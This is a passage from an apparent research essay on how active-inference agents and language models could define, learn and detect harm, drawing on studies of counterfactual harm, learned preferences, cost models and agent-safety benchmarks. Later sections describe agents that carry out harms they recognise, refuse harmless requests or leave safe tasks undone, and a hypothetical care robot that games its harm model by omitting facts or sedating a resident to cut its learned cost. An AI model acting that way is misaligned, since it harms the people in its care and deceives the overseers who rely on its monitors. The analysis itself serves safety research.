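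Expected free energy has the same limitation as a factual objective, because it depends only on how likely each state and observation is under each policy. It isn't quite a factual objective in this sense, because it includes the log of the probability the agent assigns to an outcome, which changes with the agent's forecast, while J is fixed. Suppose an agent has a preference of 0.99 for recovery and 0.01 for death. In both hospitals, each treatment scores 0.429 and no treatment scores 1.614. The agent will treat the patient, but it has no reason to prefer the treatment that doesn't kill people who would have lived. Moving the preferences from observations to states makes no difference if the only states are "recovered" and "died".

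A counterfactual version would need a default action and a richer model. The agent's transition array B records that 80% of patients recover with treatment and 50% without, but not how many of those who die under treatment would have lived without it. Richens and colleagues use a structural causal model, in which hidden facts about a patient, such as an allergy, determine what would happen to the patient under each action.

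With such a model, the designer could divide "died" into two states, "died and would have died untreated" and "died because of the treatment". Suppose the designer gives these states preferences of 0.009 and 0.001 and leaves "recovered" at 0.99. The treatment that harms nobody then scores 0.450, and the one that kills some people who would have lived scores 0.531. The agent prefers the lower score, so it correctly chooses the harmless treatment. The preferences have to be over states rather than observations, because the two kinds of death look the same.

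To avoid the harmful treatment, the agent must also prefer an unavoidable death to one caused by treatment by more than four to one. At three to one, it would still choose the harmful treatment because expected free energy favors a wider spread of outcomes.

The bigger difficulty is telling which deaths the treatment caused, because nobody can observe the same patient both with and without treatment. Given the figures above, the harm of either treatment could be anywhere from 0 to 0.2. Sawant and Stensrud (2025), in *Counterfactual Harm*, stress that even a perfect randomised trial gives only such a range, and that narrowing it usually requires untestable assumptions. Richens and colleagues suggest that an agent without a good causal model could use the top of the range. This is cautious, but here it gives 0.2 for both treatments, so the agent would again be indifferent between them.

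### Objections to the definition

The choice of default strongly affects whether an action counts as harmful. In *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022) imagine a doctor who prescribes the standard medicine to a patient who then has a rare and severe allergic reaction. If the default is to follow the guidelines, the doctor took the default action and the harm is zero. Richens and colleagues reply that a default is only a baseline for comparison, and that to find out whether the medicine hurt the patient, one should compare it with no treatment.

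That answers the example, but a designer still has to choose the baseline before the agent can calculate harm. If the care robot's default is to do nothing, then doing nothing never counts as harm, even when a resident has fallen and is still on the floor. Leaving her there would count as harm if the default were to help her up.

Some uses have a more natural default. For software that advises experts, *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (2024) compares the expert's own prediction with the one the same expert would have made using the system. The system can then do harm only in cases the expert would have got right alone.

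Beckers and colleagues use a default utility instead of a default action. On their definition, an action harms someone if it causes an outcome worse than the default level and worse than what an alternative would have caused. They give the example of a diner who doesn't leave a tip. The diner has harmed the waiter in the United States, where waiters depend on tips and it is reasonable to set the default at getting one, but not in much of Europe. They consider this flexibility an advantage, since people disagree about harm partly because they disagree about what someone was entitled to expect.

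Both approaches have difficulty when several people are involved. Suppose Alice steals Bob's golf clubs a moment before Eve would have stolen them. Bob would have lost the clubs anyway, so under the simple formula there is no harm, although Alice has plainly harmed him. Richens and colleagues deal with this by holding Eve's behaviour fixed, so they compare the theft with a world where neither woman steals the clubs. But they don't hold the torturer's behaviour fixed when someone shoots a captive to spare him from being tortured to death, because whether the shooting harms the captive depends on what the torturer would have done. Beckers and colleagues object that choosing whose behaviour to hold fixed in each case lets whoever builds the model tailor the result.

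Beckers and colleagues' own definition has a similar weakness. Richens and colleagues describe a case where Alice keeps her golf clubs and a thief robs Bob, but the thief would have been too scared to do so if Bob had been holding a club. The definition implies that Alice harmed Bob by not giving him one. Harm under this definition is also hard to compute for models with many variables or continuous ones, such as drug doses.

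The agent's list of possible actions also matters. In another example from Beckers and colleagues, a self-driving car is eight seconds from hitting a stationary car, and its driver, Bob, would need ten seconds to take over. The car steers into a fence and injures him. The manufacturer had given it only one other option in such cases, carrying on, which would have injured him more severely. Bob says he could have steered round the obstacle if the car had warned him. An active-inference agent with no policy for warning the driver couldn't compare hitting the fence with giving a warning, even with a perfect causal model of the two policies it had.

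Sawant and Stensrud raise a different problem, for definitions that count how many people a treatment leaves worse off. In their invented tuberculosis example, between a third and a half of patients do worse on strong antibiotics than with no treatment, and the same proportion do worse on weak antibiotics than on strong ones. Switching from no treatment to strong antibiotics therefore helps at least as many people as it hurts, and so does switching from strong to weak. Yet at least two-thirds do worse on weak antibiotics than with no treatment, so a doctor who made both switches would end up with a more harmful option than the one they started with.

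Richens and colleagues' measure avoids this because it weights each loss by its size and compares every action with the same default. Sawant and Stensrud prefer to drop counterfactuals and call a treatment harmful if it gives a lower average utility than the standard one. A trial can test this once someone has chosen the utilities. But by this definition, neither of the treatments with an 80% recovery rate would count as harmful compared with no treatment, although one of them, for every 100 patients treated, kills 10 who would have recovered without it.

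## Learning harm from the body and from other people

All the definitions of harm so far require someone to specify which outcomes are bad. Animals can avoid harm without a designer doing this for them. A dog with a thorn in its paw takes its weight off the paw, though nobody gave it a preference against thorns. If an artificial agent could learn about harm in a similar way, from its own body or from the reactions of the people around it, its designer might not have to choose between 0.001 and 0.01.

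### Goals set in the body

Living things survive only while variables such as temperature, blood sugar and tissue damage stay within bounds. *Active interoceptive inference and the emotional brain* (Seth and Friston, 2016) describes how the brain might keep them there using interoception, the sense of the body from within, which includes signals from the organs, hormones and immune system. The paper proposes that the brain predicts these signals just as it predicts sights and sounds, and that its predictions act as set-points, like the setting on a thermostat. If blood sugar falls below the predicted level, the error can trigger a reflex that releases stored glucose. Or the brain can give that error less precision, which holds back the reflex and lets the person make a meal instead.

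Errors like this matter to the organism in a way that most errors don't, because it can't just revise the prediction, as Kulveit's example of getting cold showed. Seth and Friston therefore think the brain's model of the body serves control more than accuracy. They also expect less exploration inside the body, since it would be dangerous to raise one's blood pressure too far just to see if it comes down again. The robot that upset a widow to learn how she would react had no such restraint, because the experiment didn't harm the robot.

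They said that no direct evidence yet existed for or against interoceptive predictions. They based the theory mainly on brain anatomy and on the idea that perceiving the body works like perceiving the world.

Kulveit suggests why evolution might have set goals in terms of bodily variables. Organisms regulated their own chemistry and looked for food long before they had brains. Once brains could learn a model of the world, it would have been hard for genes to specify "food" in that model, because each brain learns its own. But genes could build in the prediction "not hungry", using older machinery that already registered hunger, and the brain could then learn that bread and berries help. Kulveit thinks love for family could work in a similar way, though it is harder to say which bodily variable would be involved.

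### A robot's own damage

An engineer could copy this by giving a robot sensors for motor temperature, battery charge and strain on its joints, with a fixed preference for the normal range of each. The robot could then learn about dangers its designer never thought of, such as a loose stair. Kiefer would still doubt that the robot valued anything, but it would have a usable harm signal.

The signal would measure harm to the robot, though. Suppose the robot's preferences give normal motors a probability of 0.99 and overloaded motors 0.01. Lifting a heavy man overloads the motors 10% of the time. Lifting a light woman with brittle bones never overloads them, but it hurts her 10% of the time. Lifting the man scores 0.144 and lifting the woman scores 0.010, where lower is better. The robot would learn to avoid lifting the man, who is in no danger, and would keep lifting the woman even though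 it sometimes hurts her.

The robot can sometimes use harm to itself to infer harm to people. If its motors overheat in a heatwave, the residents are probably too hot as well. But carbon monoxide would kill the residents without affecting the robot, and a bath that would ruin the robot is good for them.

A designer could also link the robot's internal variables to a resident's distress, so that the robot is worse off whenever she is. The reinforcement-learning agents in *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality* helped each other only when they had such a link. However, the robot would still need a way to detect her distress, and its own body can't provide one.

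### Learning from protest and approval

People show all the time whether something is harming them. They wince, shout, complain, thank someone or ask them to stop. A robot can observe these reactions and learn which of its actions cause them, without any theory of what harm is. Its designer doesn't have to foresee that one resident hates having her hair touched, because the robot can learn this when she objects.

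A robot that prefers not to hear complaints will learn to avoid complaints, which may not prevent injuries. Suppose it prefers silence to a complaint by 0.99 to 0.01, and its model includes complaints but not pain. Gentle handling never hurts anyone, while quick handling hurts residents 20% of the time. One resident complains about 90% of her injuries, so quick handling leads to a complaint from her 18% of the time. Another resident lost most of her speech after a stroke and can complain about only 5% of hers, so quick handling leads to a complaint from her 1% of the time.

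| | Gentle handling | Quick handling |
|---|---|---|
| Resident who can speak | 0.010 | 0.366 |
| Resident who mostly can't | 0.010 | 0 |

The robot is gentle with the first woman and quick with the second. It is quick with the second because that produces one complaint in a hundred, which is exactly the rate it prefers. Saving time plays no part, since time doesn't enter the score. A stronger preference against complaints would make the robot gentle with both women, but only because some of the second woman's complaints still get through. If she couldn't complain at all, the two ways of handling her would score the same.

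An agent that learns about harm from other people's reactions also can't learn from people who aren't there. A robot that pours disinfectant down the wrong drain will never hear from anyone who swims downstream. Similarly, the simulated car would have no reason to stay behind a solid line if nobody were there to honk.

People also complain about things that are good for them. A woman recovering from a hip operation may protest whenever a robot helps her stand, although staying in bed would be worse for her. People can also welcome things that harm them. For example, a man with diabetes may be delighted by a robot that keeps bringing him cake.

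As with unreported injuries, it would be better to give the robot preferences over states. If it prefers people not to be in pain, complaints can teach it which actions cause pain. It could learn from residents who can speak that twisting an arm hurts, and then avoid twisting the arm of a woman who can't. Vets and children's nurses make similar inferences about patients who can't describe their pain. The robot has to assume that people are alike in the relevant way, which is safer for physical pain than for personal tastes, and a designer has to have specified that pain is bad.

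### Preferences learned by counting

Some researchers let the agent learn even that. Sajid, Tigas and colleagues (2021), in *Exploration and preference satisfaction trade-off in reward-free learning*, give an agent a mechanism called Pepper, which learns preferences without any reward. The agent first learns a model of its environment. It then acts for an episode, records what it encountered, and adds to a count for each kind of state or outcome:

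new count = old count + α × observation

Here α is the learning rate, and the observation is 1 for the outcome that occurred and 0 for every other outcome. The counts start equal, so the agent has no preferences at first. An outcome's preferred probability is, on average, its share of the total count. These preferences guide the agent in the next episode, and what it observes there changes the counts again.

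Suppose the care robot learns this way with a learning rate of 1, and has seen 90 residents helped, 9 delayed and 1 hurt. Ignoring the starting counts, its preference for "hurt" is 1/100, or 0.01. Ten more injuries raise it to 11/110, or 0.10. The table gives the robot's scores before and after those ten injuries, and adds a rough way of lifting that helps 90% of the time and hurts 10%.

| What the robot has seen | Preference for "hurt" | Ask first | Ordinary lift (5% hurt) | Rough lift (10% hurt) |
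|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 helped, 9 delayed, 1 hurt | 0.01 | 0.181 | 0.132 | 0.230 |
| The same and ten more injuries | 0.10 | 0.274 | 0.107 | 0.086 |

Before the ten injuries, the robot chooses the ordinary lift. Afterwards it chooses the rough lift, which injures people at about the rate it now prefers. This happens no matter who caused the injuries, even if the robot was only watching staff struggle with a broken hoist.

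The robot's own behaviour then reinforces the preference. If it keeps using the rough lift, its counts will approach 90% helped and 10% hurt, and the score for rough lifting will approach 0, the best possible. The robot will come to prefer the outcomes it is used to, including the harm, and will have no reason to stop unless some other signal counteracts that preference.

Ratoff hopes that an AI would absorb our morals by living among us. That depends on something like this process, so even an AI living among good people would also need accidents to be rare.

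### Holes, patches and grey walls

Simulated agents do learn to prefer bad outcomes in this way. In *Active inference: demystified and compared* (2021), Sajid, Ball and colleagues put an agent on a frozen lake of nine squares, one with a frisbee and another with a hole. Once the agent fell into the hole, it stayed there until the episode ended. It began with no preferences and learned them by counting its observations. It came to prefer the hole in runs where it kept falling in, and the frisbee in runs where it kept reaching it. Sajid and colleagues imagine the agent that kept falling in concluding, "I am the sort of creature that enjoys spending time in holes". An agent that was also learning what it would observe on each square explored at first, but after five trials it went straight to the hole.

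They don't count this as a failure, because in their view an active-inference agent succeeds if it learns a consistent way of behaving and keeps to it, whatever an observer thinks of the behaviour. That may be a fair definition of success for an organism, but anyone buying a care robot would also need it to behave acceptably.

Sajid, Tigas and colleagues tested Pepper on a larger lake, with ten agents and 50 episodes. When the map never changed, agents that learned preferences over states settled in a small patch. They explored most when the map changed every 20 steps. When it changed at every step, they went back to satisfying their preferences and headed for whichever of two favourite places was closer. In a three-dimensional room with coloured floor tiles, the agents came to prefer looking at the grey walls, and those that started beside a wall stayed there.

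The researchers warn that learned preferences can conflict with objective goals, and give kleptomania as an example. Without a reward, the designer loses the only clear way to tell the agent what to do, so they advise against using Pepper where people need to control the agent, as in self-driving cars. If someone did use it there, they say, the agent would have to learn precise preferences under supervision.

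### Keeping injuries out of the count

The designer could slow the change, but not stop it, by starting the robot with large counts. Counts of 90,000 for "helped", 9,900 for "delayed" and 100 for "hurt" give the robot its original preferences, and ten injuries then raise the preference for "hurt" only from 0.0010 to 0.0011.

An agent could also forget its accumulated preferences. In one version of Pepper, the agent discarded them after five episodes and kept exploring instead of settling into a fixed pattern of behavior. A robot that forgot would recover from a week with many injuries, but during that week its preferences would shift further toward harm. If it remembered only its last 20 lifts and ten of them had hurt someone, it would prefer injuries about half the time.

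It seems safer to fix the preference for "hurt" and let the robot learn only how to divide the rest, although changes in the other counts can still make it lift. If "hurt" stays at 0.001, then 90 residents helped and 9 delayed give preferences of about 0.908 and 0.091. Lifting scores 0.238 and asking 0.174, so the robot asks, and ten more injuries wouldn't change that. If the robot had seen 900 residents helped and still only 9 delayed, its preference for delays would fall to about 0.01. Asking would then score 0.777 and lifting 0.157, so the robot would lift again, even though its preference for "hurt" hadn't changed.

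The results from the small lake also support fixing some preferences by hand. An agent with a preference for the frisbee and against the hole scored an average of 99.5 out of 100. With only the preference against the hole, it never fell in, but it never fetched the frisbee either. It believed the hole could be in either of two places, one of which held the frisbee, so it avoided both. A care robot whose only preference was to avoid hurting people might likewise leave them in bed rather than risk moving them.

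A cleaner solution is to fix all the preferences. *Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference* describes a common approach in which the designer sets preferences over observations and the agent uses counts only to learn its A array. A robot with a fixed preference against cries could then learn which situations lead to them. Hearing more cries would make it avoid those situations rather than get used to crying. As before, this fails if the robot misjudges which state it is in.

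### How people learn to avoid hurting someone

People also seem to keep a fairly stable aversion to hurting others while they learn which actions cause harm. Lockwood, Klein-Flügge and colleagues (2020), in *Model-free decision making is prioritized when learning to avoid harming others*, compared two ways of learning this. Model-free learning is trial and error, in which people repeat what went well and avoid what went badly. Model-based learning uses knowledge of how actions lead to outcomes.

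The researchers recruited 41 adults and analysed the choices of 36 of them, aged 18 to 36. Each made 272 choices (9,792 in total) that determined how many painful electric shocks they or an anonymous stranger would get. They first chose between two pictures. Each picture led to its usual coloured zone about 70% of the time and to the other zone about 30%. In that zone they chose again, and a symbol showed whether the result was a shock. Nobody got shocks during the task, but participants knew that they and the stranger would receive 10% of their respective totals afterwards.

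The unusual transitions separate the two kinds of learning. Say the left picture usually leads to the blue zone, but this time it leads to yellow and the stranger gets a shock. A trial-and-error learner avoids the left picture next time. A model-based learner blames the yellow zone, which the right picture usually leads to, and so chooses left again.

People combined model-based learning with trial and error (model-free learning), but relied more on trial and error when the shocks were for someone else. The researchers fitted a weight that is 1 for a purely model-based learner and 0 for a purely model-free one. It averaged 0.55 when people were protecting themselves and 0.45 when protecting the stranger. In a separate analysis, people used trial and error more for the stranger but did not use the model any less. The difference came mainly from people switching more often after a choice that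 had hurt the stranger.

Lockwood and colleagues suggest that people may quickly come to avoid harmful actions automatically. Another explanation is that planning takes effort, and people make less effort for strangers. They think this is unlikely, because people would then probably have been careless after painless outcomes too, but they don't rule it out. Participants also knew nothing about the stranger, and might learn differently when choosing for a partner or a sibling.

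The study offers some support for giving an agent quick, habitual avoidance alongside its planning. An active-inference agent could do this by weakening its habit of taking any action that is followed by a cry. But the study doesn't show that this would hurt fewer people, because the researchers designed the task so that both strategies would lead to about the same number of shocks. People also gave the stranger about as many shocks as they gave themselves. A robot learning by trial and error could stop using a safe way of lifting someone because a person happened to cry out once, or keep using a dangerous way because nothing had gone wrong yet.

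The study also doesn't show how an agent could find out what harm is. Participants had felt the shocks beforehand, knew who would get them, and saw a symbol for each one. None had to learn from a complaint or notice a victim who stayed silent.

### Learning how much someone minds

People can also learn about harm by watching how others treat it. Yu, Siegel and Crockett (2018), in *Modeling Morality in 3‐D*, describe experiments in which someone can earn extra money by giving a stranger extra shocks. They model the value of the more harmful option as:

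V = (1 − κ)Δm − κΔs

Δm is the extra money, Δs is the number of extra shocks, and κ is the person's harm aversion. Someone with κ = 0.7 needs more than 2.3 units of money for each extra shock, while someone with κ = 0.3 needs just over 0.43.

In one set of experiments, participants predicted the choices of two agents and found out after each prediction whether they were right. The "good" agent required more than five times as much money per shock as the "bad" one. Participants' predictions fitted a model in which they estimated each agent's κ and revised the estimate after every choice, making larger revisions when they were less certain, which is a form of precision weighting. The model explained 87% of the variance in the laboratory studies and 76% in the online ones, and did better than a simpler model without this weighting.

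Participants were less certain about the bad agent's character than the good agent's, and revised their view of it more readily. When they predicted how well people would do at basketball, they were equally certain about good and bad players. Yu and colleagues think the greater uncertainty about bad character could make it easier to forgive.

An active-inference agent could make the same kind of inference, since it already takes uncertainty into account when it updates its beliefs. But the participants saw the number of shocks on the screen, so they were learning how much somebody minded causing harm, not what was harmful. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes a similar distinction. It uses a function to measure how far something promotes a given value, such as travel time for efficiency, and builds each agent's value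 system from these functions. A robot watching nurses would need to know which of their actions hurt people before it could work out how reluctant the nurses were to take those actions.

Learning a nurse's κ wouldn't make the robot adopt it, either. The designer would have to build the robot to adopt what it learned, and would also have to choose whom it learned from.

The same research complicates the idea that concern for others grows out of bodily feeling. On average, people needed more money to shock a stranger than to shock themselves. In a brain-imaging study that Yu and colleagues discuss, the response of the brain's pain regions to the stranger's pain didn't predict how large this difference was in each person. In people with a larger difference, a region involved in valuing rewards responded less to money earned by hurting the stranger. A region that may represent moral norms was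 most active when other people would have blamed the choice most. So at least in this task, people's reluctance may have come less from feeling the stranger's pain than from finding the money less attractive.

### Value cores

Bodily signals, other people's reactions and counting might together give an agent something like a character. Safron and colleagues (2022), in *Value Cores for Inner and Outer Alignment*, propose that an active-inference agent that repeatedly chooses policies and learns preferences from the results will develop "value cores". These are relatively stable, self-reinforcing states that the agent tries to return to in imagination and action. They hope that developers could cultivate agents whose value cores fit both individual and shared values. They also argue that intelligence and values are entangled in such agents, which could help avoid combining high intelligence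 with values incompatible with ours.

This proposal has some merit. People with settled characters don't become cruel after one bad week, and a robot whose gentleness had become self-reinforcing might also resist bad influences. But the frozen-lake agent's preference for holes was self-reinforcing too. Whichever values the agent acquires first become stable, so the proposal depends on who looks after the agent early on and which signals it receives. A robot raised among carers who ignored silent residents could develop a very stable habit of ignoring them.

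Nobody seems to have implemented value cores since. The nearest later work may be *Active Inference with Reusable State-Dependent Value Profiles* (2025), which gives an agent several value profiles to use in different states. Each profile combines outcome preferences, habits and a policy precision, so one could make the agent explore and another make it stick to what works. A care robot could reuse one profile across emergencies and another across quiet afternoons. But a profile doesn't have to be self-reinforcing, and its preferences could be for anything.

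## Harm representations learned from human text and judgements

If a robot learns about harm only on its own ward, its knowledge depends on who works there and which residents can complain. People have also described harm in accident reports, medical notes and novels, and developers ask people to judge whether particular texts are harmful. An agent could start from these descriptions and judgements, which cover far more injuries than will occur on any one ward.

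Such a learned harm representation could be a cost model, a separate program that reads a text and returns a number predicting people's judgement of how harmful it is. It could also be a variable inside a language model, a pattern in its internal activity that differs between harmful and harmless requests.

### A cost model trained on human judgements

A cost model is trained mostly on pairs of replies to the same prompt. *PKU-SafeRLHF* (2024) describes a dataset in which people judged helpfulness and harmlessness separately. Separate judgements are useful because clear instructions for forging a prescription are both more helpful and more harmful than vague ones.

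*Safe RLHF* (2023) explains how to train the model. It gives each reply y a cost c(y) and adjusts the costs until they predict people's comparisons:

P(y₁ more harmful than y₂) = 1/(1 + e^−(c(y₁) − c(y₂)))

If one reply has a cost of 2 and the other 0.5, the model predicts that people will judge the first more harmful 82% of the time. Comparisons alone can't show where harm begins, because adding 10 to every cost would leave these predictions unchanged. People therefore also label each reply harmful or harmless, and training compares each labelled reply with an imaginary one on the boundary, whose cost is 0. Harmful replies should end up with costs above 0 and harmless ones with costs below 0.

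The costs reflect how consistently people rank two harms, not how much worse one is than the other. If 99% of people judge a bruise worse than a scratch, and 99% judge a death worse than a broken leg, the difference in cost should be 4.6 for both pairs.

A good test of a cost model would compare its scores with new human judgements. *BeaverTails* (2023) instead reports that costs fell after researchers fine-tuned a language model to lower them, as measured by the same cost model. That shows the fine-tuning worked, but it can't reveal harms the cost model misses. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) gives two examples of the opposite mistake, in which the *Safe RLHF* cost model rated harmless replies as unsafe (0.80 and 0.70). It attributes these errors to comparisons between replies, which force the model to rank one as more harmful even when neither is harmful, and notes that words like "lock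 picking" can make a harmless reply look dangerous. But two examples chosen to promote a rival model don't show how common the mistake is.

The judgements also vary. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) cites two studies in which people comparing texts agreed with each other only 68% and 72% of the time. They were judging overall quality, and people may agree more about serious harm. The paper also notes that most such studies recruited workers only from the United States, or only from the United States and Southeast Asia.

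Developers then use the cost to train a language model. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes the usual objective of making replies as helpful as possible while keeping their average cost below a limit. As with the traffic gatekeepers' averaged risk, the average could stay below the limit even if one reply were very harmful, provided many others were harmless. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) replaces this limit with one that should hold with high probability, but the guarantee still applies only to the learned cost.

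### Harmfulness inside a language model

When a language model refuses a request, it may have represented the request as harmful, or it may only have responded to wording that usually precedes a refusal. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, tried to distinguish these two cases in three chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters (Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2).

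A language model turns each piece of text into a long list of numbers, which it updates layer by layer. Zhao and colleagues recorded these numbers at the end of the user's instruction, averaged them separately for harmful and harmless instructions, and subtracted one average from the other to get a "harmfulness direction". They found a "refusal direction" in a similar way, but recorded the numbers after the formatting that marks the end of the user's turn.

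Pushing a model's internal state along either direction made it refuse harmless requests. In Llama 3, the harmfulness direction produced refusals up to 94% of the time and the refusal direction up to 100%. The researchers then asked the models to answer "Certainly" or "No" to whether a request could cause harm. For a harmless question about how to kill the lights in a room, the right answer is "No". Pushing along the harmfulness direction tended to change the answer to "Certainly", so it changed the model's judgement of the request. Pushing along the refusal direction generally left the answer at "No", so it mostly made the model refuse without changing that judgement.

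They then used the harmfulness reading as a detector, called Latent Guard, which they built from 100 harmful and 100 harmless examples. The table compares it with Llama Guard 3, a language model trained to label text safe or unsafe, on requests where each chat model had made the wrong choice.

| Chat model | Harmless but refused: Latent Guard correct | Llama Guard 3 correct | Harmful but accepted: Latent Guard correct | Llama Guard 3 correct |
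|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 100% | 84.4% | 93.9% | 45.5% |
| Llama 3 | 78.5% | 50.0% | 59.3% | 37.3% |
| Qwen2 | 91.6% | 50.0% | 54.6% | 59.4% |

The chat models often refused requests that they represented internally as harmless. There is strong evidence only for Llama 2 that the model still represented harmful requests as harmful when it accepted them. In the other two models, Latent Guard missed more than 40% of the harmful requests they accepted.

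### Reading harm from what an agent does

An agent can cause harm without anyone writing a harmful sentence. If a user asks an agent to review an invoice and the agent pays it, the payment looks wrong only when compared with the request. Jiao and Anderson (2026), in *Agent Safety From Within*, call this unsafe tool use and distinguish it from harmful content, which is visible in the words.

Three safety classifiers judged pairs of records of an agent's actions. In the pairs for unsafe tool use, the messages and the final action were identical, but one record's description of the tool left out information. The classifiers' verdicts picked out the unsafe record no better than chance. But a direction in their internal activity ranked up to 94% of the pairs correctly, and up to 98% in general-purpose language models. Ranking accuracy was near chance when the same edit was made to a tool the agent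 hadn't used, so the direction wasn't simply detecting missing text.

The directions for unsafe tool use and harmful content were almost at right angles, and each ranked the other's pairs less accurately than its own. This matters for any attempt to represent harm with a single variable, because a detector that spots threats very well may have learned nothing about unauthorised payments.

Jiao and Anderson also trained detectors on the internal activity of ordinary language models, using six collections of labelled records. Their best version averaged 86.2 out of 100, against 62.3 for the best existing classifier. When they trained it on five collections and tested it on the sixth, the average fell to 65.7, against 61.1 for the classifier. The simplest detector dropped from 77.5 to 41.7 on one collection. Much of what it had learned seems specific to how each collection defined and presented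 harm.

### Recognising a harm and causing it anyway

The best recent evidence on whether agents act on what they recognise comes from *SEAM* (Zhou, Xiong and colleagues, 2026), which tested agents that use a computer by looking at the screen, clicking and typing. In one task, a colleague's email asks the agent to book a spa session for a client, Mei Lin. One page says the session is in a hot tub at 40°C, and another says Mei Lin is 22 weeks pregnant and should avoid water above 38°C. No page contains a warning about the booking, so the agent has to combine the two facts.

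Zhou and colleagues built 600 such scenarios, each paired with a safe version that differs in one fact, such as the tub being at 32°C. They also tested versions in which the user states the danger in one sentence. The website's log recorded whether the agent confirmed the booking, so the results didn't depend on another AI's judgement. Two human annotators reviewed a sample of the harmful tasks and said they would never carry out the requests as asked.

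The table gives some of the results. "Thinking" means that the model reasons in text before it acts.

| Agent | Caused the harm, facts on separate pages | Caused the harm, user states the danger | Completed the safe twin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-Max, no thinking | 91.6% | 10.9% | 99.6% |
| Qwen3.8-Max, thinking | 47.3% | 1.6% | 95.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, no thinking | 78.0% | 7.4% | 99.1% |
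| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, thinking | 51.9% | 2.1% | 98.0% |
| Later DeepSeek build, thinking | 17.5% | 1.1% | 93.0% |
| GPT-6.1-sol, low effort | 3.6% | 0.0% | 83.6% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, low effort | 0.0% | 0.0% | 78.4% |

The last two agents rarely caused harm, but they also left more of the safe work undone. Claude Opus 5.5 stopped without confirming in about a fifth of the safe tasks.

The other agents mostly failed despite being able to recognise the harm from the pages. When the researchers showed models the same pages and asked whether to proceed, the models that could think answered "stop" for 90–97% of the harmful tasks and only 9–15% of the safe ones. As agents, these models carried out 18–51% of the harms, and they had answered "stop" for 81–89% of the ones they carried out. If their answers had been unrelated to their actions, they would have answered "stop" for 90–97% of those, so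 recognising a harm made them only somewhat less likely to cause it.

Sometimes the agents wrote down the conflict before causing the harm. At its default setting, the later DeepSeek build did this in 81–87% of the runs in which it caused the harm. One agent wrote that an MRI scan was dangerous for a patient with a pacemaker, but still booked it. Zhou and colleagues caution that written reasoning may not show what drives an action.

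The researchers asked DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash before the final click whether to carry out the action on the page, but this reduced harmful confirmations by only 5.3 percentage points without thinking and 11.5 with thinking. The model answered "stop" in 29–45% of harmful tasks when the fact about the person was on that page, but in only 2–14% when it had read the fact earlier in an email. *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* (2026) similarly reports that models that handle images as well as text refused harmful requests less often when they used tools. Showing them the original request again before the final answer partly restored their refusals.

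Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Says Block, Still Acts*, looked for the cause inside three models with 24 to 32 billion parameters. They gave each model the same scenario twice, once to judge whether a policy blocked an action and once to choose an action. A detector trained on the model's internal state during the judging task still worked during the choosing task, so the information was still there. The detector ranked a randomly chosen unsafe case above a safe one 76–88% of the time, depending on the model.

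The researchers then changed the model's internal states directly. Changes that pushed the judgement towards "block" had 1.0–3.6% as much effect on the model's preference for the action as changes designed to alter that preference. Even when the judgement and the choice were part of the same text, strengthening the judgement had no reliable effect on the choice.

That last test kept the written verdict at "block" throughout, which removes one obvious way for a judgement to affect the action. In one of the models, Mistral, the preferred action shifted strongly when a change to the internal state was allowed to flip the verdict. The study also defines safety as obeying the scenario's stated policy, and it measures the model's preferences among actions rather than harm to anyone. Even so, its results and those of Zhou and colleagues make it hard to assume that an agent will avoid whatever it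 can recognise as harmful.

### Where an active-inference agent could use it

Active inference might help here because an active-inference agent scores every policy using its beliefs and preferences. If the language model only reports on harm and a separate planner chooses the actions, the report will be part of every decision unless the designer leaves it out of the score. The designer could connect the report to the agent in three places.

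The care robot could send a description of a planned lift, along with the resident's notes, to a harm model that returns "harmful" or "clear". The robot would then treat the verdict as an observation, which it interprets through the A array as it would a wince. Suppose the harm model flags 95% of harmful lifts and 12% of harmless ones, about as good as the thinking models that Zhou and colleagues tested. If the robot starts with a 5% estimate of the chance of injury, a "harmful" verdict raises the estimate to 29% and the robot asks before lifting, while a "clear" verdict lowers it to 0.3% and the robot goes ahead.

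The weakness is that the harm model can miss harms. If it catches only 59% of harmful lifts and wrongly flags 21% of the others, roughly as Latent Guard did on Llama 3's mistakes, a "clear" result lowers the estimated probability of harm only to 2.7%. A robot that knew these rates would still ask first, because under its original preferences it lifts only when that probability is below about 2.4%. But it can't allow for a type of injury that the harm model always misses if nobody has noticed the omission.

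A designer could make this worse by making the robot prefer "clear" verdicts rather than unhurt residents. Missed injuries would then add nothing to the score, as when the robot's camera was off. Because the robot writes the descriptions, it would also have a reason to leave out the sore shoulder.

**As a preference.** The designer could instead treat the learned cost as a negative utility and convert it into prior preferences, as before:

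P̃(o) = exp(−βc(o)) / Z

Here β sets how strongly cost matters, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. If the robot observes outcomes directly, so that ambiguity is zero, its score becomes:

G(π) = βE[c(o)] − H(Q(o|π)) + ln Z

The last term is the same for every policy, so the robot favours policies with a low expected cost, with the usual bonus for unpredictable outcomes. With β = 1, costs of 0 for "helped", 2.2 for "delayed" and 6.8 for "hurt" reproduce the robot's original preferences. The designer no longer has to choose between 0.001 and 0.01 for "hurt", but must choose β and trust that a model trained on replies to prompts will score events on a ward accurately.

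The agent may exploit errors in c. Suppose the robot could also give the resident a sedative she doesn't need. Afterwards she is quiet and doesn't complain. The cost model was trained mostly on descriptions of harm by people who were upset about it, so it gives this outcome a cost of −3. Sedating her then scores 0.05, lifting 3.20 and asking 3.10, so the robot sedates her. Raising β to make the robot more careful would strengthen its preference for sedating her.

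The more plans an agent compares, the more likely it is to find one whose harm its cost model has missed. If the model wrongly gives 1% of harmful plans a very low cost, an agent that considers a hundred unrelated harmful plans has a 63% chance of finding at least one that is misjudged in this way, and that plan will look like its best option. Korbak and colleagues give the same warning about reward models, which are only a proxy for what people want.

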